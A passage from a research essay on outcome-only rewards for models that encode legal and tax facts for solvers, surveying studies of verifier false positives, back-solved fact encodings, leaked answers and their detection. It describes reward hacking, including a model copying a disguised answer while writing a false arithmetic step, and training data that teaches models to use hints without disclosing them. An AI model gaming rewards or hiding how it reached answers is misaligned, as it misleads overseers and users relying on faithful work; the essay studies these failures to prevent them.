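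The true shares must be somewhat higher, since collisions count as right answers. Dividing by 1 - c corrects for this. With a collision rate of 5%, the shares become about 9% for GPT-4.1 and 50% for Qwen-32b, and about 0.5% and 4.8% of their rewarded encodings are unfaithful. A weaker model, which has more to gain from training, would also start with many more unfaithful encodings among its rewarded ones.

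The assumption that faithful encodings always pass is convenient, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes a similar one to focus on the effects of wrongly accepted outputs.

In practice, checkers reject some correct work. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that on 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. One rejected answer was the decimal 0.028672, where the checker expected a fraction. A faithful fact encoding can likewise fail because it records a child in a different but valid way, or because the statute program has a bug. If only half of the faithful encodings passed, the 2.1% in the example would rise to 4.1%.

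The formula also needs a collision rate weighted by how often the model makes each error, so the 12% from the plain count is the wrong figure for Maria. Both u and c describe the model before training, and they will change once the reward starts to favour some encodings over others.

Whether c counts as a false-positive rate, as RLVR research uses the term, depends on what the reward is for. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the reward should reflect valid reasoning. If the designer only wants right answers, such an answer isn't an error, and a report on the checker could truthfully give a false-positive rate of zero.

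Two sets of cases can also have the same rate of accepted errors but different patterns. One set might have scattered accidental collisions, while in the other every collision comes from recording heads of household as single with an extra person. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes arithmetic experiments in which systematic false positives led training to collapse and random ones did not. The damage depended on the pattern of errors, not the overall rate. I therefore worry more about one rewrite that works in 40 cases than about 40 unrelated accidents, and the log from the counting procedure should group accepted errors by type and show how many cases each type passes in.

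### Fuzzing the reward program

Software testers have long looked for bugs by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzed the programs that assign rewards, before any training. He started from tasks with known answers and generated outputs by category. Most were wrong, with errors such as a contradictory answer or a missing field. He then ran each output through two checkers, one with deliberate bugs and one stricter, and logged every case where they disagreed.

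The bugs were ordinary. A mathematics checker accepted the first number it found in the text, or a nearby wrong value. A checker for tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software) confirmed that the required fields were present but ignored their contents. A code checker ran only the visible tests and accepted printed text as proof of success.

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted by the buggy checker | By the stricter checker |
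|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 87% | 0% |
| Code | 56% | 0% |

Ray wrote the stricter checkers with these categories of error in mind, so their acceptance rates of zero are limited evidence of how strict they are. The intermediate steps are more useful. For mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the acceptance rate from 83% to 23%, and adding a tight numeric tolerance cut it to zero. For tool calls, the rate was 75% when the checker looked at the tool's name, and 37% when it also checked that the values were right.

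Ray also tested software that people use in practice. The library math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, and in all 10 the right value appeared in the prose but not as a properly marked answer. Another checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76% of the outputs, compared with 90% for math-verify. A checker can be stricter because it reads fewer formats, so a team should look at both how many wrong answers it accepts and how many outputs it can read.

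Ray searched a fixed pool of answer templates using only the buggy checker's rewards, and found such a hole within two queries in 94 of 100 mathematics trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials. He did not train a language model, so this doesn't show how quickly a real training run would find one.

The tool-call checker is the closest comparison to a statutory reward, because a fact encoding is also a set of fields that can hold wrong values. Ray could remove the false positives by repairing the checker, but no repair to a statutory answer check would catch the wrong encoding "single, three people", because it gives exactly $3,100 under a correct program with exact matching. To use Ray's method on statutes, a team would also have to compare each encoding with the gold facts, allowing for equivalent ways of writing them.

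### The claim that a legal verifier can't be gamed

Heydari and Leowald propose more than repairing bugs. They argue that when people or a second model judge outputs, a capable model learns to satisfy the judge instead of the underlying standard. They would replace the judge with a small program that checks formalized law. No language model can influence the program's verdict, and if its solver reports that a constraint holds for all inputs, then it does. They call this "a perfect reward signal for training" and base their claim that the reward is non-gameable on it. Others make similar claims for much simpler checks. *Checking the Checkers* cites PRIME, a training method whose creators describe exact matching as unhackable.

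The argument is strong for the task Heydari and Leowald have in mind, turning statutes into code. A program gets full marks only if it is well-formed and passes a suite of tests taken from legal commentary and worked examples. If a wrong rule had an independent 50% chance of passing each test, it would pass ten tests about once in a thousand attempts. The mistaken allowance of $4,000 per person would fail the first test that used a family's true facts.

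They also propose comparing the program's structure with the statute's, and claim only to narrow the specification gap between the law and the program.

One remedy they suggest, that tools such as CUTECat could generate hundreds of thousands of tests, is weaker than it sounds because the generated inputs don't come with legally correct answers. A lawyer still has to work out each answer, unless the input makes the program crash or exposes a conflict between rules.

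This kind of reward would protect the encoded facts much less. A statute program has to work for everybody, so a team can test it on many people. Maria's encoding describes one person, and the outcome-only reward tests it once against one number. If a wrong encoding had an even chance of passing a yes/no question, the reward would accept it half the time, not once in a thousand. In Heydari and Leowald's trade sanctions example, a language model does encode a client's facts. The formal check then covers the cited precedent, its analogy to the client's situation, consistency with US sanctions rules and whether the argument skips a stage of the legal test. None of these checks would reveal that the model had recorded a false fact about the client.

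Their faithfulness score, based on translating a program back into prose, would help if a team applied it to facts. Prose generated from "single, three people" would contradict Maria's story. But in their design, the formal check decides whether the reward is positive, and the other scores only change its size. A false encoding that passed the check would therefore still get a positive reward. That reward could fall below the average of a group that contained faithful encodings, but if the only encodings that passed were false, training would reinforce them. Comparing the two pieces of prose also requires a judge, which the design was meant to avoid.

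Their first example, calculating deadlines under the German Civil Code, shows how a collision can arise under a real law. A one-month period that starts with an event ends on the same day of the following month, or on that month's last day if it has no such day. A deadline that falls on a weekend moves to the next working day. Suppose a letter arrives on January 30, 2026, and the recipient has a month to respond. The period ends on Saturday, February 28, so the deadline moves to Monday, March 2.

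A letter that arrived on any of the six days from January 28 to February 2 would have the same deadline. A model could therefore record any of the five wrong dates and earn the full reward. The verifier would correctly confirm that the deadline follows from the date it was given. If interest also ran from the day the letter arrived, all five wrong dates would produce the wrong amount.

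## What training does when wrong encodings are rewarded

A model that learns to calculate German deadlines can earn the full reward with any of five wrong dates, just as a model that encodes Maria's case can earn it with "single, three people". Rewarding a wrong encoding once changes the model very little, but training repeats the update thousands of times, and each update shifts how often the model writes each encoding. Whether a wrong encoding disappears or becomes dominant depends largely on how often the model wrote it at the start.

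### Equal credit, unequal growth

Suppose the model writes eight encodings of Maria's case. Two are faithful, one is "single, three people", and five give the wrong tax. Each of the three that give $3,100 has an advantage of about +1.29, and each of the others about -0.77. The faithful encoding gets this credit twice and "single, three people" gets it once, only because the model wrote the faithful one more often.

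The same holds on average over many groups. Take a simplified model that keeps a separate score for each complete encoding and writes high-scoring encodings more often. If training follows the gradient of the pass rate, the scores change like this:

```
encoding that passes:  change =  step size * P(encoding) * (1 - P(pass))
encoding that fails:   change = -step size * P(encoding) * P(pass)
```

Neither line depends on whether an encoding is faithful. Of two passing encodings, the more common one gains more at every update, so its lead grows. The table shows these updates for a model that starts with a pass rate of 30%. Its values are derived rather than measured, and the derivation treats all failing encodings as one.

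| Faithful / unfaithful at the start | When 90% pass | When 99% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% / 10% | 75% / 15% | 92% / 7% |
| 15% / 15% | 45% / 45% | 49.5% / 49.5% |
| 10% / 20% | 15% / 75% | 7% / 92% |

The first and last models have identical reward curves, although the first ends up mostly faithful and the last mostly unfaithful. Even in the first row, the unfaithful encoding is more common at a pass rate of 90% than at the start. A team that stopped training there would have tripled the reward but increased the number of false returns.

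Training for longer helps less and less, because the factor (1 - P(pass)) approaches zero as the pass rate approaches 100%, and the updates shrink with it. The model then more or less keeps whatever mix of faithful and unfaithful encodings it has. Outcome-only rewards also saturated in the access-policy experiment of Arunkumar and colleagues.

### The task-advantage theorem

An encoding consists of several choices, and a model can get one right and another wrong. Barzilai and colleagues work out what a reward for the final answer does to each choice. The effect depends on the ratio introduced earlier, the chance of passing with a certain step divided by the chance without it, which they call the *task-advantage ratio*. Call the step A and its ratio ρ. They prove that one update changes the step's score, on average, by

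```
η * γ² * P(A | pass) * (1 - P(A)) * (1 - 1/ρ)
```

Here η is the learning rate and γ is a constant that sets how strongly the scores affect the output. Only the last factor can be negative, and it changes sign at ρ = 1. The proof also gives a simpler form of the same expression:

```
η * γ² * ( P(A | pass) - P(A) )
```

Training therefore makes a step more likely if the step is more common among passing outputs than among all outputs. If the model that records Maria as single 60% of the time counts two or three people equally often, the correct count appears in 50% of all its encodings but only 40% of those that pass, so training makes the correct count less likely. The correct age for Maria's child is equally common in both groups, so training on this reward doesn't teach the model to read ages.

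The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The correct sequence of steps always passes, which rules out a buggy statute program.
- The model already has a fixed set of skills, and training only changes how often it uses each one.
- Different skills never produce the same output at the same step.
- The chance of choosing a skill at one step doesn't depend on what the model wrote before.
- Training uses passing outputs only, with no penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

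The fourth assumption is the least realistic for fact encodings, because a language model can fit the household size to the filing status it has already written. Barzilai and colleagues describe their model as a behavioural abstraction of fine-tuning and leave open whether anyone can measure or control the ratio in real language models.

Their theory is fairly reassuring about accidental collisions. If each wrong step leaves the output a chance λ of passing, whatever the other steps are, the ratio for the right step is 1/λ. The ratio is 20 when a wrong fact passes 5% of the time, and 2 on a yes/no question where it passes half the time. In both cases training finds the correct steps, and the number of updates it needs grows at most with the square of the number of steps. Raising λ from 5% to 50% only about doubles their upper bound on the number of updates.

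Progress can be much slower if a right step helps only when every other step is also right. Barzilai and colleagues study a puzzle of this kind, in which any wrong combination of choices passes half the time. With ten choices and a model that starts by guessing, a right choice is only about 1.002 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. They think such extreme cases are unlikely in practice, because a wrong reasoning step usually makes a correct answer less likely.

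They also show that a poor starting model can settle on the wrong steps for good. In their example the model makes two choices. Two right choices always pass, two wrong choices pass on half the prompts, and one of each never passes. At both steps the model starts with the same probability p of choosing correctly, so the ratio for a right choice is

```
ρ = p / ((1 - p)/2) = 2p / (1 - p)
```

This equals 1 when p is one third. A model that starts above one third ends up always right, while one that starts below it ends up making both wrong choices every time and passing half the time, even though a perfect solution was available. Training favors the wrong pair in that case because a model that rarely makes either right choice will hardly ever make both.

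### A wrong fact and a wrong rule that protect each other

The same reasoning applies when a model writes both the rules and the facts. If every training case is an unmarried parent with one child, the earlier pair of errors, a household of one and an allowance of $4,000 per person, passes. The right fact with the right rule also passes, but either error alone fails.

Let q be the probability that the model writes the right rule, and assume that it chooses the fact independently. The right fact passes only with the right rule, so it passes with probability q. The wrong fact passes only with the wrong rule, so it passes with probability 1 - q. The ratio for the right fact is

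```
ρ = q / (1 - q)
```

At q = 0.3 the ratio is about 0.43, and training suppresses the right fact. This follows from the theorem, but nobody has measured it on statutes.

The rule also changes during training. If r is the probability of the right fact, the ratio for the right rule is r / (1 - r). If a model usually gets the fact right, training therefore moves it towards the right rule, but a poor rule also moves it towards the wrong fact. With small updates and large batches, the outcome depends only on whether r + q is above or below 1.

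| Right fact at the start (r) | Right rule at the start (q) | Pass rate at the start | Where training ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 34% | Right fact, right rule |
| 60% | 30% | 46% | Wrong fact, wrong rule |
| 30% | 30% | 58% | Wrong fact, wrong rule |

The weakest of the three models starts with the highest pass rate, so a team choosing a starting model by its reward would choose that one. All three finish at 100%.

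Both end points are stable. Once the model nearly always writes the $4,000 rule, an occasional correct count of two people almost always leads to a wrong answer, so training discourages it. Training keeps the correct fact and rule in place in the same way. To leave the wrong end point, the model would have to correct both the fact and the rule in the same output often enough to affect training.

The dividing line is the same without the assumption of independence. If the model adjusts the fact to the rule it has just written, complete encodings compete as in the first table, and whichever passing pair starts out more common comes to dominate. The right pair starts with probability rq and the wrong pair with (1 - r)(1 - q), so the right pair is more common exactly when r + q is above 1.

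More varied training cases lower the threshold for favoring the right fact. If the wrong pair cancels in only a share k of the families, the ratio for the right fact becomes q / (k(1 - q)), which exceeds 1 when q is above k / (1 + k). If every family has one child, the model must use the right rule more than 50% of the time. That threshold falls to 33%, the same as in Barzilai and colleagues' example, if half the families have one child, and to 20% if a quarter do. Varied cases also make a bad outcome easier to detect, because in that last case a model stuck with the wrong pair would pass only a quarter of the time.

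Holding a correct set of rules fixed removes the bad end point, because with q = 1 the wrong count never passes. The ratio is then infinite, and training can only move towards the right fact. This is a strong reason to give the model a tested statute program and ask it only for the facts. But if the fixed program has the wrong allowance, q is 0 and training can only move towards the wrong fact.

Even when the program is correct, errors in two facts can keep each other from being corrected. "Head of household" with two people gives the right answer, and so does "single" with three people, but "head of household" with three or "single" with two gives a wrong one. The filing status now has the role that the rule had before. These errors cancel for every head of household, so k stays at 1 however many of them the training set includes.

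### When accepted errors take over

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* studies the same problem for any checker that accepts some wrong outputs. Still assuming that correct outputs always pass, it tracks the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. *Hack bias* always pushes this share up, and gets stronger as accepted errors become more common. The share also depends on *correctness-to-hack leakage*, which occurs when an update that favours correct outputs over rejected ones favours accepted errors even more. Leakage can also be negative, in which case it pushes the share down.

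In the simplified model with a separate score for each encoding, leakage is always negative. The two forces balance when half of the passing encodings are wrong, which is why the larger group won in the first table. A real model shares its parameters across encodings, so the balance can be different. Suppose most failing encodings leave out family members. Training then pushes the model to list more of the people in the story, which helps it count Maria's child but also makes it more likely to wrongly count the visiting grandmother.

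The paper's experiments confirm that errors can grow from a minority. In a small artificial problem, models started with errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of accepted outputs. When errors started at 10%, both the reward and the share of correct outputs rose. At 30%, the share of correct outputs rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. At 50%, the share of correct outputs fell throughout. A team that checked correctness only early in the 30% run would have concluded that training was working.

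The effect was larger in Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. It had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint, which was a wrong answer with the right last two digits, so copying it earned the reward. The model first learned from a mix of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% failures. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

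Training favored copying even though the initial mix contained just as many correct answers, probably because copying is one simple behavior that works on every prompt, while a correct answer requires a series of correct replacements. The experiment put a very easy shortcut in every prompt, so the 2.2% shows how severe the problem can be but doesn't predict results on tax cases. However, a statutory prompt that mentioned the expected tax would offer a similar shortcut.

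The paper also proves that the training record alone can't reveal accepted errors, even if it includes every prompt, output, reward, probability and gradient. None of these would change if different accepted outputs were the correct ones, so no alarm based on them can distinguish a run with accepted errors from a run without any. For the same reason, no automatic correction that uses only the record can guarantee fewer errors without also losing correct outputs.

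The proof covers only monitors that have no information about correctness beyond the model and the reward. Anyone who reads Maria's story can still see that "single, three people" is wrong. The proof does rule out shortcuts such as judging the facts from the shape of the reward curve. It also applies to the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, which uses only that information. Such a penalty would preserve the starting model's habits whether or not they are faithful.

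In the digit task, outside information worked very well. The paper's correction uses *audits*, which label some accepted outputs as correct or wrong. It pushes down the audited errors in a direction that doesn't change how fast the pass rate grows. The model got 97.2% of test answers right when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when only a quarter were. For statutes, an audit would mean comparing an encoding with the story, which takes more work than checking digits and leaves more room for disagreement.

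### Better answers without better reasoning

A more realistic training run shows a milder version of the same pattern. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images and text, using GRPO with a reward for the final answer. They then tested it on 2,500 questions from five benchmarks and had a second model judge whether the written reasoning supported the answer. In one example, the reasoning arrives at -11 but the final answer is 10.

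| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 49.0% | 53.6% |
| Correct answers that the reasoning doesn't support | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| Correct answers with consistent reasoning | 47.3% | 47.4% |

Training raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but nearly all of the net gain came from correct answers that contradicted the model's own reasoning. Correct answers with consistent reasoning peaked at 51.2% after 20 to 30 training steps, then declined for the rest of the 140 steps while overall accuracy held up. Stopping early would have given a better model, but knowing when to stop would have required measuring consistency.

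The 3B model started with more unsupported correct answers than the 7B model, and both got worse with training. After training, 7.0% of all multiple-choice answers were correct but unsupported, compared with 3.1% of answers to open questions. Both figures had risen, and the gap between them fits the idea that more bad reasoning is rewarded when a correct answer is easier to reach by accident.

The effect reversed when Jia and colleagues trained on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems without images. Accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.0%, and unsupported correct answers fell from 1.9% to 1.2%. Outcome-only training therefore doesn't always damage reasoning. The two datasets differ in more than whether they include images, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible. The judge also made mistakes, for instance when the answer options appeared only in an image it had no access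 to.

The image study applies only indirectly to statutes, because its model wrote both the reasoning and the answer, so the two could contradict each other. When a program calculates the tax from the encoded facts, the answer always agrees with those facts. Any mismatch must be between the encoded facts and the story, and a check that compares the reasoning with the answer would miss it.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) also bears on the role of starting habits. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle. To measure whether the model used its reasoning, they cut the reasoning off at different points and checked how likely the final answer already was. To measure whether the reasoning was complete, they checked whether another model reached the same answer from it, with and without the question.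 Use of the reasoning declined on 19 tasks, and completeness declined on 17.

Use and completeness both tended to persist through training, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.62 between their values before and after. A little supervised training on good examples before reinforcement learning raised both, and they kept improving during it. For a statutory system, this suggests teaching the model to encode facts carefully before rewarding any answers. The two measures wouldn't detect a wrong encoding, though, since "single, three people" fully determines the tax of $3,100 and would score perfectly on both.

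### Training on real statutes: DEONTICBENCH

Dou and colleagues' training run on DEONTICBENCH is the closest thing to a direct test. Besides the 376 SARA cases, the benchmark contains 5,314 questions on state housing law, 300 airline baggage cases and 242 immigration appeals. To find hard cases, they ran three leading models twice on every problem and kept the problems where at least one attempt failed. People then removed ambiguous cases. Some of the remaining cases formed the test set, and the others went back into the training data.

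They trained Qwen2.5-32B to write Prolog for both the statute and the case. The model first imitated the benchmark's reference programs. Next came *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which taught it to prefer those programs to the output of the untrained model. The last stage was reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation. The model wrote five programs per case, and there was no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The reward was

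```
1                     if the program's output matches the label exactly
0.2 * name overlap    if the program does not run
0                     otherwise
```

The name overlap compares the predicates in the model's program with those in the reference program only by name and number of slots, so even this partial credit doesn't depend on whether the facts are true. A program that gives Maria's wages as 50,000 gets the same overlap as one that gives 40,000.

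The rewards are also oddly ordered, because a program that crashes can get up to 0.2 while one that runs and returns a slightly wrong tax gets nothing. If none of the five programs gives the right answer, the update favours those that crash but use familiar names over those that run. Dou and colleagues added the partial credit to give a weak signal when code fails, but don't report whether it had this side effect.

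The table shows results on the hard test cases when the prompt included worked examples. For yes/no questions, the score is macro-F1, which averages a separate score for each of the two answers.

| Hard cases | Untrained | After imitation | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARA, tax amounts (accuracy) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Airline fees (accuracy) | 15.9 | 53.5 | 58.0 | 60.4 |
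| SARA, yes/no (macro-F1) | 29.1 | 41.6 | 43.1 | 54.0 |
| Immigration appeals (macro-F1) | 10.3 | 35.0 | 45.7 | 46.4 |
| Housing (macro-F1) | 35.1 | 42.0 | 44.2 | 43.0 |

Imitation produced most of the improvement. Reinforcement learning added eleven points on the yes/no tax questions and little or nothing elsewhere. That gain is uncertain because there were only 30 such cases and the confidence intervals overlap widely. Accuracy on tax amounts stayed below 10% with every training method and prompt style. On the immigration appeals, the trained model did no better than chance, which is about 50 because the cases are evenly split.

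Dou and colleagues didn't check whether the programs that passed had the right facts, and their error analysis covers only the failures of other models. The run shows that outcome-only training on statutes can leave a model very weak at calculating tax, but it doesn't show whether the share of unfaithful programs grew.

Training may have reinforced wrong encodings. The model wrote both the rules and the facts, so an error in one could cancel an error in the other. Most of the training problems had only two possible answers, so a flawed program could often get them right by luck. The model would also have learned any compensating errors in the reference programs during the imitation stage, before reinforcement learning began. Comparing the facts in passing programs with the stories, before and after reinforcement learning, could settle the question with fairly little work.

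A new run would probably start from a more accurate model. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same hard tax amounts without training them. Qwen3.5-35B got 34% right when the statute was in its prompt. GPT-5.2 went from 30% to 60% when it could search the statute with command-line tools, although the same tools cut Qwen3.5-35B's score to 11%. These scores are also for final answers, so they show fewer visible errors but not how many hidden ones remain.

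### Runs that reward more than the answer

As of December 2026, no published run appears to train a model on statutes and reward the accuracy of the encoded facts. Heydari and Leowald's untested design allows for a graded reward with a separate weight for each stage of verification.

Some training runs outside law do reward parts of the output. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) compares three reward schemes for models that write Prolog. One adds credit for similarity to a reference program. Another reduces the credit for structure by 80% when a program only states a number as its answer. A hard-coded answer is the extreme case of an unfaithful encoding because it needs no facts. DEONTICBENCH's housing prompt also forbids hard-coded answers, but the reward doesn't enforce the ban, so a program that only prints the right "yes" or "no" earns full reward. Penalizing bare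 numbers would still not discourage "single, three people", which has all the structure of a faithful program.

*VeriLogic* (2026), a November run on logical reasoning, goes further. The model submits a proof with its answer and earns separate rewards for the answer, the proof, and the agreement between the proof, the reasoning and the answer, so a correct answer alone doesn't earn full credit. But the checks don't verify every reasoning step written in ordinary language. In a tax case, the sentence that turns Maria's story into facts would be one of those steps, so a valid proof could still start from the wrong fact that her household has three people.

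## Keeping the expected answer away from the model that encodes the facts

To back-solve Maria's case, a model needs the $3,100 figure before it finishes encoding the facts. The outcome-only reward doesn't supply it, because the comparison with the gold answer happens only after the encoding is done. But the figure can reach the model in other ways, and some are easy to block.

### How the answer reaches the model

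The question often reveals the expected answer. SARA's yes/no items are claims to check against a story, and some state an amount, such as "Alice's total exemption for 2015 under Section 151(a) is equal to $4000". In DEONTICBENCH, the model reads the claim before it writes any rules or facts. Kordjamshidi and colleagues also included the question in their encoding prompts.

The stated amount may be wrong, because Holzenberger and colleagues wrote the cases in pairs, one where the provision applies and one where it doesn't. A model that always fitted its facts to the claim would fail about half the time. But a false claim is a very weak test of the facts. If the claim is that Maria owes $3,300, the right answer is "no", and an encoding that gives any other amount earns the reward. Of the 26 wrong encodings counted earlier, 22 would pass. Only three would pass if the model had to produce the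 correct amount, $3,100, itself. It is better to ask how much Maria owes and let ordinary code compare the result with the claim.

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) lists answers leaked in the prompt and questions with very few possible answers as sources of shortcuts that a model's plausible reasoning can hide.

The case description can also reveal the expected answer. The immigration records in DEONTICBENCH contain the appeals office's analysis, which strongly indicates the decision, so Dou and colleagues had a model write a facts-only version of each case, which people then revised. This removes the explicit conclusion, but a writer who has read the decision may still pick the facts that favor it.

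A model can also work out the tax in its reasoning before it writes the facts. When Jurayj and colleagues asked GPT-5 for SARA's tax amounts without a program, it got 76 of 100 right. A model that has correctly calculated Maria's tax can notice that carelessly entering "single" gives the wrong total, and add a third person to correct the total instead of rereading the story.

Weaker models can't get far by fitting facts to their own estimate of the tax. In the tests by Kordjamshidi and colleagues, GPT-4o got 10% of the numeric cases right when it calculated the tax itself and 82% when a program calculated it from GPT-4o's facts, so most of the program's correct answers can't have come from facts fitted to GPT-4o's estimate.

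A model's private calculation can also undermine the safeguard of accepting an answer only if two attempts agree. Jurayj and colleagues tested this safeguard by comparing two programs, and by comparing a program with a direct calculation. When o3 wrote both the rules and the facts, requiring two programs to agree reduced the number of right answers from 75 to 65 and wrong ones from 15 to 9. Agreement between a program and a direct calculation means little if the model has already done the calculation and fitted its program to the result.

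Access to the solver makes fitting much easier. The agents in *DAR* see the question and can make unlimited tool calls within ten minutes, including running Python, and each result goes back into their context. Dou and colleagues don't report whether any agent adjusted facts to reach an amount. In Maria's case, a short script could run all 27 combinations of readings and return the four that give $3,100, only one of which is faithful.

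Retries can gradually reveal the expected answer. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), a training method for reasoning models, shows the model its failed response, its score and part of the solution, and instructs it to maximize the score. The new response must not mention the old one or the feedback, so a reader would not know the model had seen them. DEONTICBENCH's single retry for reference programs reveals much less. But even learning only that an answer was wrong helps a model that has enough attempts. If each wrong encoding has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten independent ones passes is about 40%.

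### Remembering the benchmark

A model may also have learned the answer in its original training. SARA has been public since 2020, and OpenAI used it in the launch of GPT-4.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested for this with a multiple-choice quiz. For each SARA case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made four copies, replacing a few ordinary words in each with synonyms. In the first round, the options were these four copies and "none of the provided options", which was correct. This round showed which positions a model tends to choose whatever they contain. In the second round, the original text replaced one of the copies, in a position that the model rarely chose, and the model had to identify the exact text from the dataset. The contamination score corrects for the choices a model would make anyway:

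```
score = (observed - expected) / (1 - expected)
```

If a model finds the original 91% of the time in a position that it would otherwise choose 10% of the time, its score is 90%. The reported ranges run from the lowest to the highest estimate across positions.

| Model | Contamination score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.5% to 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8% to 37% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium reasoning effort) | 67.1% to 73% |
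| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.5% to 92% |

These numbers are high, but recognizing a text does not show that a model back-solves. The altered copies keep the case's answer label, so a model can pick out the original without remembering the answer. A stronger model might also pick the original because it reads more naturally, although the instructions for making the copies were meant to prevent this. Memorization also need not produce false facts, because SARA's gold facts are public too, and a model that had memorized them would write faithful encodings.

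The link with performance is also weakest where back-solving would matter. When answering yes/no questions directly, Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.9% and GPT-4.1 scored 85.7%. When they wrote facts for the program, they scored 86.8% and 83.5%. If remembered answers were guiding the choice of facts, the model that recognizes SARA best would probably have kept more of its lead. This is only an association between models that differ in many other ways, and it can't rule out back-solving in particular cases. Kordjamshidi and colleagues say that such correlations don't establish causality, and they then tested the models on altered cases.

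### Training examples written from the answer

A team that lacks worked examples may give a model each question with its answer and ask for the steps in between. Training on these examples can teach a model to back-solve before reinforcement learning starts.

Developers have run into this problem and mostly treated it as one of wording. The model in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) often justified an answer by saying it had been provided, so the paper used a more detailed prompt and a second model that kept only explanations that read like independent analysis. *SkillFactory* (2025) gave the model the correct answer as a hint on questions that were too hard for it, told it never to mention the hint, and discarded any response containing the word "hint". Both filters keep examples in which the model used the provided answer without saying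 so.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* that concealment can make a model's reasoning depend more on the answer. They gave Qwen3-4B questions from a public chatbot-comparison site with finished answers, had it write the reasoning, and measured how strongly the answer shaped that reasoning. The first measure counts distinctive words that the reasoning shares with the answer. The second compares how certain the model is of each next word with and without the answer in view. The third measures how much easier the answer is to predict once the reasoning is known. The scores below are rescaled, and lower scores mean less dependence.

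| How the model wrote the reasoning | Shared words | Influence on each next word | Answer predictable from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Told not to reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Told so more forcefully | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Wrote an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the visible overlap but increased the answer's influence on each word. Peng and colleagues compare this to people trying not to think of a white bear, though they have not tested whether the mechanism is the same. Their remedy is the outline, which lists steps such as "calculate the ratio" without values.

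They then trained other models on 100,000 such examples, written by a larger model. Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, fell from 70.0 to 33.3 after training on the plain version. It scored 40.0 after training on the outline version and 44.2 after training on a refined version, whose examples were written by a specially trained model. Visible answers can't explain the whole drop, because the training data also contained little competition mathematics. The differences between the trained models are better evidence, since all of them were trained on the same questions and answers.

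*See, Think, Learn* (2025) keeps only correct solutions that the model produced without seeing the answer. Peng and colleagues' results are mixed on whether this is better. On a benchmark of open-ended questions, training on the best of three attempts made without the answer scored 46.7. Plain answer-visible reasoning scored 44.0, the outline 48.2 and its refined version 55.1. So for general skill, showing the model the answer can work better than hiding it, if done carefully.

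I wouldn't carry that conclusion over to fact encodings. The benchmark rewards good responses without checking whether each step is true, but a single false entry makes Maria's encoding unfaithful. Dou and colleagues at least looked for the problem on statutes. Reviewers of a sample of DEONTICBENCH's reference programs had to confirm that the facts matched the case "without label leakage".

### Detecting reasoning that starts from the answer

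The closest measured parallel to back-solved facts comes from mathematics. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on problems whose prompts contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem ID. A 3-billion-parameter model learned to copy the ID and failed when the ID was missing or wrong.

Its written reasoning hid this. In a problem about arranging seven books, a model that had seen the correct answer, 48, in the prompt wrote that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 equals 48. The product is actually 96. This false step corresponds to Maria's third household member.

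When Wang and colleagues disguised the answer more thoroughly, replacing a number such as 12 with a calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3, the model took longer to exploit it but still earned nearly the full reward. A statutory question that mentions Maria's taxable income of $31,000 instead of her tax would probably be no safer.

To detect copying, the researchers cut the reasoning short, as Yu and colleagues did, and recorded how often the model's immediate answer earned the reward. A model that copies the answer can earn the reward after very little reasoning, so they flagged responses that succeeded earlier than was usual for the model before training. They scored detection by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes missed cases and false alarms. On mathematics problems, the test reached nearly 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. On programming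 problems, the test scored 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning scored less than 0.1. The test still scored above 0.8 when only about a quarter of the mathematics problems contained the answer, a mix closer to that of a training set where only some questions state an amount.

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, measured whether a model needs its reasoning at all. They trained OLMo-3-7B-Think on 5,000 examples of each of three puzzles, with the correct answer in the prompt, to write out the reasoning anyway. If p is the probability of the model's answer with the reasoning and p0 the probability without it, their measure is

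```
necessity = (log p - log p0) / -(log p + log p0)
```

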